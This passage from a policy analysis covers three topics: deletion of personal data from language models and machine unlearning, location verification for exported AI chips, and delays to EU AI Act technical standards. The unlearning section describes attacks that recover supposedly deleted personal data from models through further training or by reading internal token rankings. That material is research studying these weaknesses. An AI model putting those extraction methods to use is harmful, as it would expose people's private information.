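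Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has also stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. *Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position in which whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that extracts it. This position fits the technology best, because the same model may reveal one person's number in answer to a simple question and another's only after thousands of attempts.

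Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, where they had to decide whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. In the same month the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The two decisions concern different models and different laws. The premise that a model contains identifiable data is true for some people and some models but not others, so a regulator can't settle it for all of them at once.

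### California's definition

The California Legislature settled the question by definition in Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), which amended the CCPA so that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Governor Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, according to Francis, Do and Gray's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*

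Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations for AI Models* reports that Bauer-Kahan compared language models to data compression. In a letter asking for a veto, the industry association CCIA (2024) called it "inaccurate and misleading" to treat AI systems as a format for personal information. The comparison to compression holds for passages a model has memorised, but no program can decompress a model to recover the rest of its training data.

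A system can also be "capable of outputting" data that its model doesn't contain. For example, a chatbot that searches the web can output a phone number that its model never learned. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, pointed out that neither the bill nor the CCPA defines "artificial intelligence systems", and that the difference between a model and a system matters a lot here. If the system includes its output filter, a company could arguably comply by blocking the number, but a filter isn't enough if the law applies to the underlying model.

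Staff at California's privacy agency thought the bill only restated existing law. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the agency's board to support it, explaining that people's rights to access, correct and delete their information already applied to AI systems. But the deletion right is narrower than the debate suggests, because the CCPA excludes most publicly available information and the right covers only what a business collected from the consumer. A Californian can use it against a company that trained a model on their support chats, but probably not against one that scraped a public web page about them. The GDPR has no general exclusion for public information.

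### What a developer can do

A developer that accepts a deletion request has four main options.

| Response | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the data | The whole training run again | The deleted files did not influence the new model |
| Retrain one separable part | A fraction of the training run, and usually some accuracy | The same, if the developer built the model in parts |
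| Approximate machine unlearning | A short extra round of training | Usually none, only test results |
| Filter the output | Little for each request | None about the model, and the filter can miss things |

Retraining gives the clearest result, but *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls it computationally prohibitive for modern language models. At the optimistic chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, repeating Llama 3.1 405B's training run would cost about $27 million. A developer could batch deletion requests and retrain once, but could hardly do so within a month.

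The guarantee also covers only the files the developer found. One person's details may appear on hundreds of pages, some under a misspelt name, and they are hard to find for the same reasons as a copyrighted work in training data.

### A worked example of separable training

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, called shards, and training a small model on each. The models never exchange information, and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the work further, because retraining can restart from the last copy made before training reached the item.

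With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining about one twentieth of the system. If requests fall at random and the developer handles K of them together, the expected share to retrain is roughly

1 − (1 − 1/20)ᴷ

The expression in brackets is the chance that a given request misses a given shard.

| Requests | Share retrained if handled together | Total retraining if handled one by one |
|---|---|---|
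| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 95% | 300% |

At 60 requests, or three per shard, nearly all the saving is gone. Deleting one person's data can also count as many requests. If ten pages about someone are scattered at random across the shards, deleting them means retraining about 40 per cent of the system.

More shards would speed up deletion, but each model would then learn from less data. Using 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy considerably, but the developer then can't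 delete anything from that first model.

Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that requests affect only about one item in a million. In a dataset of a billion documents, that is 1,000 requests, so a developer that handled them together would need well over 300 shards to save much retraining. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the trade-off between the work each deletion takes and the number of models to maintain remains unsolved. Developers also can't divide a model they have already trained in one piece.

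### Whether unlearned data stays unlearned

Because retraining is so expensive, most research concerns approximate machine unlearning, which changes the existing model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training objective on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to predict each next token correctly. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's abilities.

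Three benchmarks dominate the field. TOFU has 4,000 questions about invented authors, which researchers teach to a model and then try to remove. MUSE uses news articles and books. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and researchers check whether the model's score falls. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *PrivUn* that all three test only whether someone can get the information by asking, not whether a determined attacker can bring it back.

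The researchers tested 19 unlearning methods on a small Llama model trained on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For each method, they asked the model for people's contact details, then trained it further on 50 samples and asked again. The table gives the share of details recovered for two of the methods. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material.

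| Model | Asked directly | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| After NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| After RMU | 0% | 18.3% |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

Under direct questioning, a model treated with NPO does almost as well as one that never had the email training, but further training brings nearly everything back. The last row shows how much an attacker can get even from a model that never had the email training. This may be because company addresses follow patterns or because Llama's original training data included the same public emails. RMU comes close to that figure, but it cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 27 to 8. One method that replaced the correct answers with random ones raised direct recovery to 41 per cent.

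In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered data that a model had been made to unlearn, without training it further. They trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of the data. After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking of possible next characters. The researchers recovered up to 97 per cent of the postcodes by choosing the lowest-ranked letter or digit at each step.

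These attacks require more access than an ordinary chatbot user has. Hu and colleagues needed the model's internal scores, which anyone can compute for a published model. Further training requires either a copy of the model or a service that lets customers adapt it. Such services are common, and Mahoney's memo describes how researchers at Indiana University used one to get the email addresses of New York Times reporters out of ChatGPT's model.

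An attacker who trains a model on the deleted data may also be teaching it that data again. A better test is to train the model on half of the deleted material and question it about the other half. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that a 2024 study using this test found recovery rates above 88 per cent, and that later work found even training on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning.

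Newer methods do better, but none matches retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.97 out of 1 on part of TOFU, compared with 0.64 for NPO, but an attacker can still weaken its effect by retraining the model. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists such attacks better than older ones but falls short of a retrained model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports traces of removed information in models' internal states and proposes training against a probe designed to detect them.

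Apparent resistance to attack can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP's biology and cyber questions after an attack. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

Most of these experiments used small models that had recently learned the data in a separate round of training, so the figures may differ for large commercial models. The experiments still show that a model's refusal or failure to answer is poor evidence of deletion. A person who asks a chatbot for their own address and gets no answer can't tell whether the company retrained the model, suppressed the answer or installed a filter.

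### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the confusion comes from treating removal and suppression as one aim, when achieving one doesn't achieve the other. Removal means that certain data had no influence on the model. Suppression means that the model or the service around it doesn't output certain content.

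A filter can stop a system from outputting a phone number that the model still contains. Even if a developer retrains a model without any page about a patient, the model may still infer the patient's illness from other people's records and details in the user's prompt. Under a literal reading of AB 1008, the retrained system would still be capable of outputting personal information.

Which aim matters depends on the complaint. Someone who never consented to the use of their data wants it removed, and may not care what the model can infer from other people's data. If the complaint is that a person's address keeps appearing in answers, that person wants it suppressed, and retraining might not achieve this. The two aims can conflict, because a company may have to keep the address to recognise and block it.

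Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance, and they want courts and regulators to judge whether a company made reasonable efforts. Their group includes researchers at Google and Microsoft, which would benefit from that standard. These affiliations don't affect the technical distinction. But the standard needs a test for what counts as reasonable effort. Without one, a company could install a cheap filter and claim it had fulfilled the deletion request.

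### What regulators and courts have accepted

European authorities have accepted suppression in some settings. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from search results in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a search engine links to pages that other people publish, while an AI developer chooses its training data. In April 2023 Italy's privacy regulator allowed ChatGPT to return after banning it for about a month. OpenAI had told the regulator that it couldn't correct false statements about people, and offered a way to have inaccurate information erased instead.

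The EDPB mentions output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but only as extra safeguards that can help a company justify using the data. It doesn't state that either satisfies an Article 17 request. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model.

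The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to delete whole models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, whose app stored users' photographs, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with those photographs. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid contained a similar requirement for facial recognition.

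These orders do not assume that engineers can take one person's data out of a model. A company can delete a file of parameters without knowing what any of them does. The remedy fails if other people have already downloaded the model, and an inspector may struggle to confirm that no copy remains. Deleting a whole model is also more suitable when a company built it on unlawfully collected data than when one person requests deletion, since everyone else would lose the model too. Bogen and colleagues call deleting a whole model for one person an extreme reading of Article 17.

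The EDPB requires any such order to be proportionate, and regulators may consider a measure's technical and financial feasibility as well as the gravity of the breach. This protects developers from losing a model over a minor error. It also means the more a model cost to train, the stronger its developer's argument for keeping it, even if the developer could have made deletion cheaper by training the model in separable parts.

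## Proposals to verify where AI chips are

Governments can try to track the chips that train and run AI models because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a trained model without leaving a trace. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions, helped by the chain of server makers, distributors and resellers between a chip's designer and its final user. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

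That estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers have to model how much remains hidden. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether the hidden share is 50 or 90 per cent. The true total would be twice the detected amount at 50 per cent and ten times at 90 per cent.

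Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading chip designer, Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News (2026) in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Newsweek reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

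### How the bill's wording changed

The main proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The original text, posted by the House Select Committee on China, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip before export. Covered chips are broadly the advanced data-centre chips already under export control.

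The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, requires that within a year every exported chip have a mechanism "that enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. The mechanism must use "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". It can be a periodic on-site audit, a periodic attestation by a trusted company, a location check based on signal delay, or any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds convincing. The Commerce Department must first study the options, and the mechanism requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with the department's recommendations.

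The first version depended on chips being able to prove where they are. The June version needs only one reliable method of some kind, and the department could comply without making any chip report its location. The feasibility qualifier also excludes any technique that matures between enactment and the final rule, although a separate provision lets the department require better mechanisms later.

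The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. In November, Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December. The bill was not yet law at the start of December.

A rule that relies on location checks assumes that someone can determine a chip's location remotely, that smugglers cannot easily defeat the check, and that knowing the location helps stop diversion.

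### What a signal's delay proves

Satellite positioning is a poor fit for this purpose because a smuggler can fake the signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended measuring delay instead. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

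greatest possible distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

If signals travel through optical fiber, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Radio links can carry signals faster than fiber, so a regulator worried about a well-funded smuggler should calculate the distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond.

| Reply time | Farthest the chip can be, over fibre | Farthest at the speed of light |
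|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

A short delay can prove that a chip is near, but a long one can't prove that it is far away, because a congested network can also slow the reply from a nearby chip. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is close to where it should be, but it can't show that a chip is in China.

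This determines where the servers have to go. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is not in China by either measure. Bangkok is about 830 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there has to respond to a Bangkok server within about 8 milliseconds, or 5.5 by the stricter measure, which is easy for a data centre in the same city.

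The Singapore server can't show that a chip in Bangkok is outside China. The cities are more than 1,400 km apart, so a reply takes at least 14 milliseconds, and detours and equipment along the route might raise that to 25. A chip in Hainan could also reply within 25 milliseconds. Verification is even harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. Only a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds would rule out China, and the chip may need much of that time to compute its answer. The premise that delay can establish location is therefore true for data centres that are close to a landmark and far from the border of a forbidden country, but doubtful for those near the border.

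A regulator needs a landmark server near each cluster of data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing the 2024 study, puts the cost of a network of "several dozen" servers at less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) cite the same study in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, but put the cost at under $1 million for software development plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the profits of a large chip designer.

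Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that compares the delays with past measurements and picks the most likely location. This estimate is more precise but, unlike the circles in the table, it is reliable only if nobody deliberately slows the signal.

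### What the chip has to do

Timing a reply is useful only if the right chip sent it. The landmark therefore sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. The random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance, and the key stops another computer near the landmark from replying in the chip's place. Every millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 100 km to the maximum distance calculated from the reply time, so slow signing can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

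Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, already has the features that the delay check requires. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and the chip checks at start-up that its control software is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype of the delay check on H100s. Nvidia's own version started with its newer Blackwell chips, and in December 2025 the company was examining whether older generations could use it, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025).

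Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, not to resist an owner with physical access to the chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the H100's protection against reinstalling old software is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed. The June text of the bill doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require hardware changes, so chips' existing defences may have to suffice.

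A smuggler might extract a chip's key, take control of a landmark, or use faster connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. These attacks matter more if they work on many chips at once. An attack that takes a skilled team days in a laboratory for each chip would be expensive for a ring that moves thousands of them, but a software flaw could expose every chip that runs the software. The premise that smugglers can't easily defeat the check is therefore plausible for ordinary smugglers as long as nobody finds such a flaw, but weak when a government owns the chips and wants to defeat the check.

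### Nvidia's objections and its own system

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

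Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers. It uses communication delays and other data from the machines to judge whether chips are at authorised locations. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) puts the tool's coverage at more than 100,000 chips.

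This largely settles the first of the three tests. A chip designer can perform the duty for customers who cooperate, and it is no longer fair to call the duty "potentially infeasible". The number of chips covered doesn't show how often the software fails to confirm an honest customer's chip, or whether it would catch a dishonest customer.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers could use the location-verification mechanism to locate chips in sensitive American systems, or even to disable them. The June text partly addresses this concern, since it does not apply to chips inside the United States and doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or anything else that limits what a chip can do. But a designer may well put the same software on every chip it sells, including those sold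 in the United States.

### Chips that do not answer

A smuggled chip in a disconnected Chinese data centre never replies to a landmark server. Since a slow reply can't prove that a chip is far away, a missing reply is the main evidence of smuggling that the system can produce. That evidence is useful only if an official knows which chips should reply and is told which ones don't.

The bill is weakest on reporting and record-keeping. Under the committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes a reporting requirement" for chips that the mechanism fails to confirm. Under the June text, the rule "may include" one. Both versions also let the department decide whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user. If the department used neither power, it could run a working delay check and learn very little from it.

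Chips that have not been smuggled can also stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, about 450 of every 100,000 exported chips would stop responding each year because they had been replaced, and maintenance and network faults would add to that number. Investigators could handle 450 cases a year, especially as smugglers tend to move whole servers, whose chips would all stop responding at the same time.

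The delay check also doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they are switched off. American authorities have secretly put physical trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Inspectors can visit the data centre instead, but they can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shipped servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Asking each chip to sign a random number would have exposed the replicas, because they can't produce a signature.

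CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends using delay checks to produce leads and inspections to follow them up. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any of them. That ranking depends on the researchers' assumptions, and only a field trial could show what share of smuggled chips either method would find. CSET also wants a certified third party to run the landmarks, because a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest when it reports on its own customers. With these additions, the proposal could pass the second test, that someone else can check compliance.

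### Chips in the right place with the wrong user

Knowing a chip's location doesn't by itself stop anyone from moving it. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. The bill can plausibly help catch large smuggling rings sooner. But Chinese developers can rent chips in another country over the internet, so location checks leave a large gap if the aim is to keep advanced computing power from them.

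*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, makes this point with a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Fleet Intelligence has made it hard to maintain the essay's claim that location tracking is infeasible at scale, but the example still holds because a delay check would give the same result for either user.

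Nvidia and the US government have begun to address who uses AI chips, separately from where the chips are. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to AI servers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that these rules particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore. Both measures depend on cloud companies knowing their customers, which is a different premise from being able to verify a chip's location.

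### What a treaty would need

Some supporters hope that the same tools could one day verify compliance with an international agreement on AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, found that policy texts routinely assume abilities that nobody has demonstrated. Laws with compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. Export controls assume that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries. Treaty proposals assume chips that can count their own operations or prove what they computed.

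Ansari rated 20 mechanisms from the published literature. Some appear in more than one row because their easy versions are much closer to being ready for use than their secure versions.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training in cooperative data centres; rough power monitoring; trade data analysis; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls on chips; monitoring chip factories and restricting chipmaking equipment; reporting of large training runs |
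| Near-term: engineering but no basic research | Location by signal delay; chip registries; identity checks on cloud customers; recognising training that someone tries to disguise; proof of a chip's identity and software with commercial security features; limits on cluster size; comprehensive controls on chip production |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a model was trained; proof of what a chip is running; a tamper-proof processor that vouches for the chip's work; off-switches; remote disabling; licences that the chip itself enforces |
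| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve; limits on networking built into chips |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of other people's papers, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The April 2026 rating for location already looks cautious for cooperative customers, given Nvidia's deployment.

Location is among the easier things a treaty would have to verify. Inspectors might confirm that 10,000 chips are in a declared data centre and still not know whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model. Counting operations and proving how a model was trained would address that, and both are in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in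 2026, enough of them would therefore be in use between about 2032 and 2034.

The opponent would also be stronger than a smuggler, who has to hide from the authorities, because a government that breaks a treaty controls the building, the network and the chips. Ansari doesn't think hardware can be made tamper-proof against such an owner, and proposes a standard closer to nuclear inspection, under which tampering has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

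## The EU's high-risk rules and the technical standards they waited for

Much of the EU AI Act concerns ordinary software whose mistakes can seriously harm people, which the Act calls high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, while Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Articles 8 to 15 set out what these systems must achieve but leave most of the measurable content to harmonised standards, which were unfinished when the Act passed.

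### Broad words by design

Article 15 requires "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Article 10 requires providers to check their data for "possible biases", and Article 9 requires them to identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Breaking these rules carries the same maximum fine as breaking the marking duty, but the Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy.

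The vagueness is deliberate. Pouget (2023), in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, explains that EU product laws state only essential requirements and leave the tests, metrics and development methods to harmonised standards. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but a company that does gets a presumption of conformity, while one that doesn't usually has to prove that its own solution protects people at least as well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that a standard accurately reflects the Act. The presumption applies once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal.

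Articles 8 to 15 therefore depend on the technical premise that experts know enough to write such standards. The Act's timetable also depended on the forecast that they would finish the standards before the rules applied.

### What a standard on accuracy has to specify

A test standard needs a metric, something to test, a threshold and a set of conditions. One test in the European toy standard, EN 71-1, has all four. It uses a cylinder about 32 millimetres across, and no loose part of a toy for children under three may fit wholly inside it in any orientation, because a part that fits could choke a child. The lift standard EN 81-20 similarly limits the force needed to stop a closing door to 150 newtons. Two competent laboratories that test the same toy or door should get the same result.

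| | Toy for a small child | Credit-scoring model | Loan adviser built on a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Whether a part fits in the cylinder | Several, which can rank systems differently | A grader's judgement of free text |
| What to test | The toy | Past borrowers with known outcomes | Questions that resemble whatever staff will ask |
| Threshold | No part may fit | Depends on the cost of each kind of mistake | The same, for many more kinds of mistake |
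| Conditions | Any orientation, without squeezing the part | Borrowers and an economy like those in the data | Wording, settings, tools and documents, all of which can change |

Even for a credit-scoring model, accuracy alone is a poor guide to usefulness. Suppose a bank tests a system on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 failed to repay. A system that approves everyone is right about 9,500 borrowers, or 95 per cent, but is useless because it identifies none of the 500. A second system flags 400 of the 500, but also flags 950 borrowers who repaid. It is right about 8,950 borrowers (400 + 8,550), or 89.5 per cent, so a standard requiring 90 per cent accuracy would reject it and accept the first system.

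A standard could instead set a minimum share of bad borrowers the system must catch and a maximum share of good ones it may flag. But the second system turns away more than two good borrowers for every bad one it catches, and whether that is acceptable is a value judgement. That judgement would also be different for software that looks for tumours. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned European standard on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". Such a standard can set out how providers should choose and report their metrics, but it can hardly set one threshold that suits both banks and hospitals.

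Article 15 applies to a general-purpose model when someone builds a high-risk system on it, such as a chatbot that helps bank staff assess loan applicants. Paul and Nandy (2026) argue in *Governance-as-Code* that Articles 8 to 15 presume a limited set of possible outputs and the same output whenever the input is the same. Neither is true of this chatbot. A bank can compare a credit score with what the borrower later did, but a paragraph of advice may have the right figures, a wrong explanation and an important omission, and someone has to decide how much each counts. Published test questions are also a problem, because the model may have seen them in training. A standard could set out how laboratories should write new ones, but then each laboratory would use a different test.

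The conditions can also change after the test. In an example from Paul and Nandy, a chatbot answers from a library of documents. Three weeks after the provider's assessment, staff rebuild the library, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4 to 9 per cent. The model hasn't changed, so in their view the rebuild isn't a "substantial modification" and the Act doesn't require a new assessment.

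Random variation is easier to deal with. Suppose a standard allows five wrong answers in 100 questions. A chatbot with a true error rate of 9 per cent would pass about one test in ten, and one with a rate of 4 per cent would fail about one in five. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 50 wrong answers, the worse chatbot would almost never pass and the better one would fail about one test in 20. A committee can write the number of questions into a standard today, but it would struggle much more to list the odd wordings and deliberate attacks that a robust system has to withstand.

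### Pouget's warning

In January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, Pouget, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned that the EU would rely on standards that did not exist and that engineers might be unable to write. Neural networks, the technology behind most recent AI, can learn patterns that their makers never intended. Some learned to recognise the background of a picture instead of the object in it. Others relied on pixel patterns invisible to humans, which researchers discovered only when somebody thought to test for them. Users got ChatGPT to produce dangerous content within hours, even though its developer had tested it. Pouget argued that if the world's leading engineers did not know which tests would reveal such failures, a standards committee was unlikely to know either.

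Pouget foresaw three possible outcomes. The standards might be weak and rely on tests that bad systems could pass. They might be vague or late, which would leave assessors and national authorities to decide case by case. Or the EU might set requirements so strict that they kept neural networks out of many high-risk uses, which Pouget thought could be the right result. Pouget conceded that existing tools might be enough for narrow, low-risk uses, and that standards for monitoring and record-keeping would help to weed out bad systems.

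Pouget doubted that anyone could build "a net of tests without significant holes", which is a demanding measure of success. Standards for toys and cars have holes too, and committees close them after accidents. But physics lets engineers generalise from one crash test to other crashes, as Stanovsky and colleagues pointed out, and language models have no equivalent.

### Deadlines and drafts

According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The Act was published in July 2024, so the experts spent the first 14 of those 23 months drafting standards without a final published text of the law. In April 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026.

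The Commission then moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules for Annex III systems were due to start. Even standards finished by that deadline would have left no time for the Commission to review them or for companies to adapt. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

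One standard, EN 18286, is in use. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning a provider's procedures, documentation and controls. It does not specify how accurate the provider's product has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

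| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft out for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Draft out for comment, 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (Article 13) | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy (Article 15) | Project begun, 4 August 2026 |

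The committee first planned a single part on accuracy and robustness, and StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* invited experts to contribute to it. The drafters have apparently split it since. The German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives the start date of the separate accuracy project as 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The work began earlier than that date suggests, as a combined draft had already been out for comment by January. Still, more than three years after the Commission's request, the experts were reorganising the accuracy part while other parts were out for public comment.

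EN 18286 took about 50 weeks from the start of public comment to the day it became applicable. At that pace, the standards on risk management and logging would be usable in spring 2027. A draft that goes out for comment in January 2027 would be usable no earlier than mid-December 2027, and the standard on accuracy would probably come later.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the work closely, attributes the delay partly to the size of the task and to disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules. Who takes part matters because the experts also make value judgements, such as how many good borrowers a bank may turn away. Pouget reported that human rights organisations were nervous about leaving such questions to industry-led bodies with more experience of physical safety. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho,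 took up part of this concern by asking the Commission for more openness about how these bodies develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### A start date tied to the standards

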